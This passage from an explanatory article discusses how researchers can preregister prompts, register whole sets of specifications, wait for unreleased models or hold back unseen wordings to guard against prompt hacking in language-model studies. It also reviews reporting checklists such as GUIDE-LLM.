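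Researchers disagree about how strictly to treat departures from the plan. Vaccaro accepts them if the researcher discloses and justifies them, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise says the aim is "not rigid adherence". The plan for one study in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), registered on November 3, 2026, was much stricter. It fixed the prompts, the scoring, and even the graphics card and its driver. Any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdicts for that study. This rule is hard to abuse, but it can also mean discarding a sound result because of a trivial change.

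Preregistration does little good if nobody compares the plan with the paper. Collins, in *The preregistration halo*, describes a paper whose authors said they had preregistered all their confirmatory tests, although the plan did not include the analysis behind the claim in the title. Collins suspects that the reviewers didn't check the plan.

### Does it help when a rerun costs a dollar?

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argued that preregistration makes sense for traditional experiments because they are expensive. When an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro quotes this line but concludes the opposite, that preregistration can replace the limit that high costs used to impose. Reanalysing published studies is also nearly free, but researchers now widely register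 their plans for it.

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Horton and colleagues accept that "prompt hacking" is easy and offer two other remedies: repeating the experiment under many variations of the prompt and publishing the code. In one of their experiments, simulated people with different politics judged whether it was unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Horton and colleagues translated the prompt into ten languages. They also had GPT-4 write ten similar scenarios and ten "adversarial" ones designed to draw different answers. They report that the effects persisted across these variations.

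Those variations are better evidence than a single preregistered prompt would have been, particularly since GPT-4 wrote many of them. The disagreement is also partly due to a difference in purpose. Horton and colleagues use simulations to find ideas about people, which researchers then have to test on people, so a result that depends on a lucky prompt should fail that test. Claims about a model's own disposition usually don't get a later test of this kind.

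Publishing the code helps less than it seems to. Vaccaro objects that it leaves reviewers to find the specifications that would have given a different answer, and they have little time and must pay for the runs. Other researchers sometimes test alternatives, as Himmelreich did with the trolley prompts, but by then OpenAI had retired one of the two original models. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) emphasizes validation more and recommends that researchers provide evidence that the model did its task faithfully. That works well for labelling texts, where people can check the labels, but less well for measuring dispositions.

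A more cynical objection is that a researcher can search through prompts first, then register the winning one as if it were the first attempt. Vaccaro answers with the pilot history, which forces a dishonest researcher to lie on the record. This probably helps honest researchers who would otherwise forget to mention their pilots, but it won't stop someone who is willing to lie, because readers may see no trace of the discarded runs. Stronger protection requires a final test on something the researcher could not have tried, such as an unreleased model or unseen wordings.

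Vaccaro mostly concedes another objection, that any single registered prompt is arbitrary. Registering one wording without trying others removes the bias from picking the prompt with the most favorable result, but it does not reduce how much results vary between prompts.

### Registering a whole multiverse

The solution is to register the set of specifications and a rule for combining their results. Vaccaro mentions a specification curve, pooling in a multilevel model, and a worst-case summary as possible rules. These rules can lead to different conclusions from the same data. The table shows the outcome of applying four versions of them to the 24 results for M and N.

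| Rule for concluding that M takes more risks | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The median is positive and passes the joint test | 11 points | Yes |
| The 95% interval for the average over wordings is above zero | 2 to 22 points | Yes |
| At least 95% of specifications favour M | 92% | No |
| Even the lowest estimate favours M | −2 points | No |

A researcher who registered the 24 specifications without a rule for combining their results could still choose the conclusion after seeing them. The right rule depends on the claim. Pooling the results suits a claim about the average equivalent wording, while a claim that M is bolder under every wording calls for the worst case. But a worst-case test becomes harder to pass as specifications are added, because each one is another chance for noise to produce a negative estimate. A researcher who registers this test should set a margin for noise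 or collect enough replies to make the noise small.

The plan should also state who decides whether the wordings are equivalent and how to handle a specification under which a model refuses everything. Otherwise, the researcher can still exclude wordings as invalid after seeing that they gave unwelcome results.

Researchers who preregister a multiverse can still report unexpected results. If M gambles wildly under one of the system messages, for example, they can report this as an exploratory finding and register a new study to test it. They can also commit to estimating the size of an effect rather than centring the plan on a significance test.

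### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration normally works because the data don't exist when the researcher writes the plan. With an available language model, the researcher can generate the data before registering the plan. Thomas and colleagues address this in their June 2026 paper by using a model that hasn't been released at registration, so nobody outside its developer can tune a prompt on it beforehand. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a definition of which future models are eligible, and runs the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards.

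The definition of an eligible model has to be precise enough for someone else to apply, or the researcher could skip an inconvenient release. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on criteria such as price, benchmark scores and the share of invalid replies. The plan should also cover what happens if a new family appears.

They evaluated the protocol on two labelling tasks in which the effect a dishonest researcher wanted was absent. In the first, models labelled the 100 peer reviews from 2020, and a configuration counted as a hack if the model labelled at least 3% as AI-generated. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and had to pick the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. A configuration counted as a hack if the model picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs, which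 would falsely suggest that a diet had worked.

They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. For each hack, they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released. The configuration failed to carry over in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). They also followed their own advice by registering the study on March 25, 2026. The next eligible model was Grok 4.20, released six days later. Of the seven configurations that had hacked its predecessor, only the one that used a very high temperature on the diaries worked on it.

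For the diaries, 44 of the 184 valid results (24%) were hacks, and hacks carried over to the next model 27% of the time. A configuration that had worked on the previous model was therefore only slightly more likely to work than an arbitrary one. For the reviews, the figures were 12% and 26%, so a configuration that had worked before was more than twice as likely to work as an arbitrary one.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because many of those hacks were probably luck. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would score 53% or higher about three times in ten. Running the same prompt on fresh diaries might have exposed many of the same hacks without a new model.

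The peer reviews are a better test, because rerunning the batched prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would not have removed its quirk of labelling some of the reviews as AI-generated. On the next model to give valid replies, all three batched configurations gave 0%. But batching had also produced hacks on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the quirk had persisted within the Claude family, which is a good reason to make several developers' models eligible. When all the eligible models came from one developer, the protocol still blocked at least half of the hacks, though some of those samples were very small.

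The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researcher chose the configuration strategically, by registering either the one with the highest score on the latest model or the one that had worked most often so far. A researcher might do better by secretly registering several plans and publishing the one that succeeds. If each plan independently has a 27% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 79% of the time. Registries make this harder. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) eventually makes every plan public.

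A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only about ten days for the next model. Waiting for a newer model without registering would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 configurations.

### If the new model really is different

Thomas and colleagues tested whether the safeguard would also block true findings. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. When one model detected the difference, the next model detected it about as often as the first model did on a new sample.

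That result is reassuring for research about diaries, where the truth doesn't depend on which model reads them. But a disposition is a property of the model, so a finding can be true of one model and false of its successor. Suppose a researcher finds that a model flatters users, registers the test, and sees no flattery in the next release. The original result may have been a fluke of the prompt, or the developer may have fixed the problem. The researcher can't tell which from this protocol, and Thomas and colleagues didn't test a case like this.

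The researcher could separate the two explanations by also testing the old model with wordings nobody had tried on it. If the old model still flatters users and the new one doesn't, the models differ. If neither does, the first result probably came from the prompt. The researcher should therefore state in the registration whether the claim concerns one model or a whole class. A failure to replicate on the next release counts against a claim about chatbots in general, but not necessarily against one about a named version. A comparison between M and N has to be tested on those two models, so the researcher can't wait for a new one.

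### Held-out wordings

For claims about existing models, a researcher can hold back prompts instead. Machine-learning researchers already keep a test set that they don't use during development, and a set of unseen wordings can serve the same purpose.

Suppose M gambles 4 percentage points more often than N on average across equivalent wordings, and this difference has a standard deviation of 8 points between wordings. The researcher pilots 20 wordings, making 200 offers to each model under each wording. Sampling noise gives each measured difference a standard error of about 5 points, so the 20 results have an expected standard deviation of √(8² + 5²), or 9.4. The highest of 20 draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest measured difference would average 4 + 1.87 × 9.4, or about 22 points.

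| What the researcher tests | Expected lead for M |
|---|---|
| The best of 20 wordings, in the pilot | 22 points |
| The same wording, with new replies | 17 points |
| New wordings | 4 points |

Collecting new replies to the winning wording removes only the part of its advantage that came from luck in the pilot. Real differences between wordings make up 64/89 of the pilot variance, so 72% of the winner's 18-point advantage over the average remains, or about 13 points. Adding the true average lead of 4 points gives an expected lead of 17. A researcher who stopped there could report a successful replication, but the figure would be about four times too large for the general claim. With new wordings, the expected lead falls back to 4 points.

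The researcher also needs enough new wordings to detect a lead that small. With 40 new wordings and the same number of offers, the variance of the average lead is 89/40, so its standard error is about 1.5 points. A typical result would be a lead of 4 points with a 95% interval from 1 to 7. This would support the claim that M takes more risks on average, but with a much smaller lead than in the pilot.

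The held-out wordings must be independent of the prompt that did best in the pilot. If the researcher asks a language model to paraphrase that prompt 40 times, the paraphrases will probably share whatever made it the best, and the lead seen in the pilot will shrink less than it should. It is safer to collect 60 wordings from people who have seen only the claim, pick 20 at random for the pilot, and register the other 40 without testing them. The held-out wordings can be used only once, so a researcher who dislikes the result and revises the experiment needs a new set.

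### Reporting standards and who uses them

A reporting standard is less demanding than preregistration because researchers can fill it in after the study. Crainic and colleagues propose a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard for research that uses language models. They developed it because researchers who simulate survey respondents often don't disclose the choices behind their prompts, such as the persona and the question framing. Disclosing these choices would let readers see which specification produced a result, but wouldn't by itself reveal how many others the researchers had tried.

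The same gap appears in GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural science that Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published in July 2026 in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They had 80 experts vote on 22 possible items and kept the 14 that more than two-thirds supported. Reporting the exact prompts was supported by 98.8% of the experts. Only 36.2% supported explaining why the researcher chose those prompts, and 48.8% supported comparing the results with other models, so both became optional. No item covers discarded prompts, so a researcher who tried fifty prompts and kept one could complete the checklist truthfully without mentioning the other 49.

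Some experts told Feuerriegel and colleagues that they had voted only for items that apply to nearly every study, so the low votes don't mean that the experts thought prompt choice unimportant. The supplement also warns that researchers could game results through careful prompting, and that preventing this may require preregistration. Thomas and colleagues are less hopeful about checklists in general, which rely on researchers to report on themselves.

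The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) extend reporting to prompt templates, context files and descriptions of the tools a model can use. The psychology workflow recommends saving every raw reply before a program sorts it into categories. Other researchers can then apply their own rule for non-answers without paying for new data, even after the model is no longer available.

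So far, preregistration of prompts seems to depend mostly on individual researchers. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their study of what makes agents break rules, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues registered their test of partisan vocabulary. Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to encourage or require preregistration, or at least to make authors say whether they preregistered and justify it if they didn't. She also wants funders to consider making it a condition of grants. Thomas and colleagues suggest only that publishers and conferences encourage it. Neither paper names a journal, conference or AI company that requires researchers to register their prompts. The GUIDE-LLM website has completed checklists for several papers, but some of those papers are by the checklist's creators, so the checklists are more useful as examples of how to fill in the form than as evidence that others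 have adopted it.
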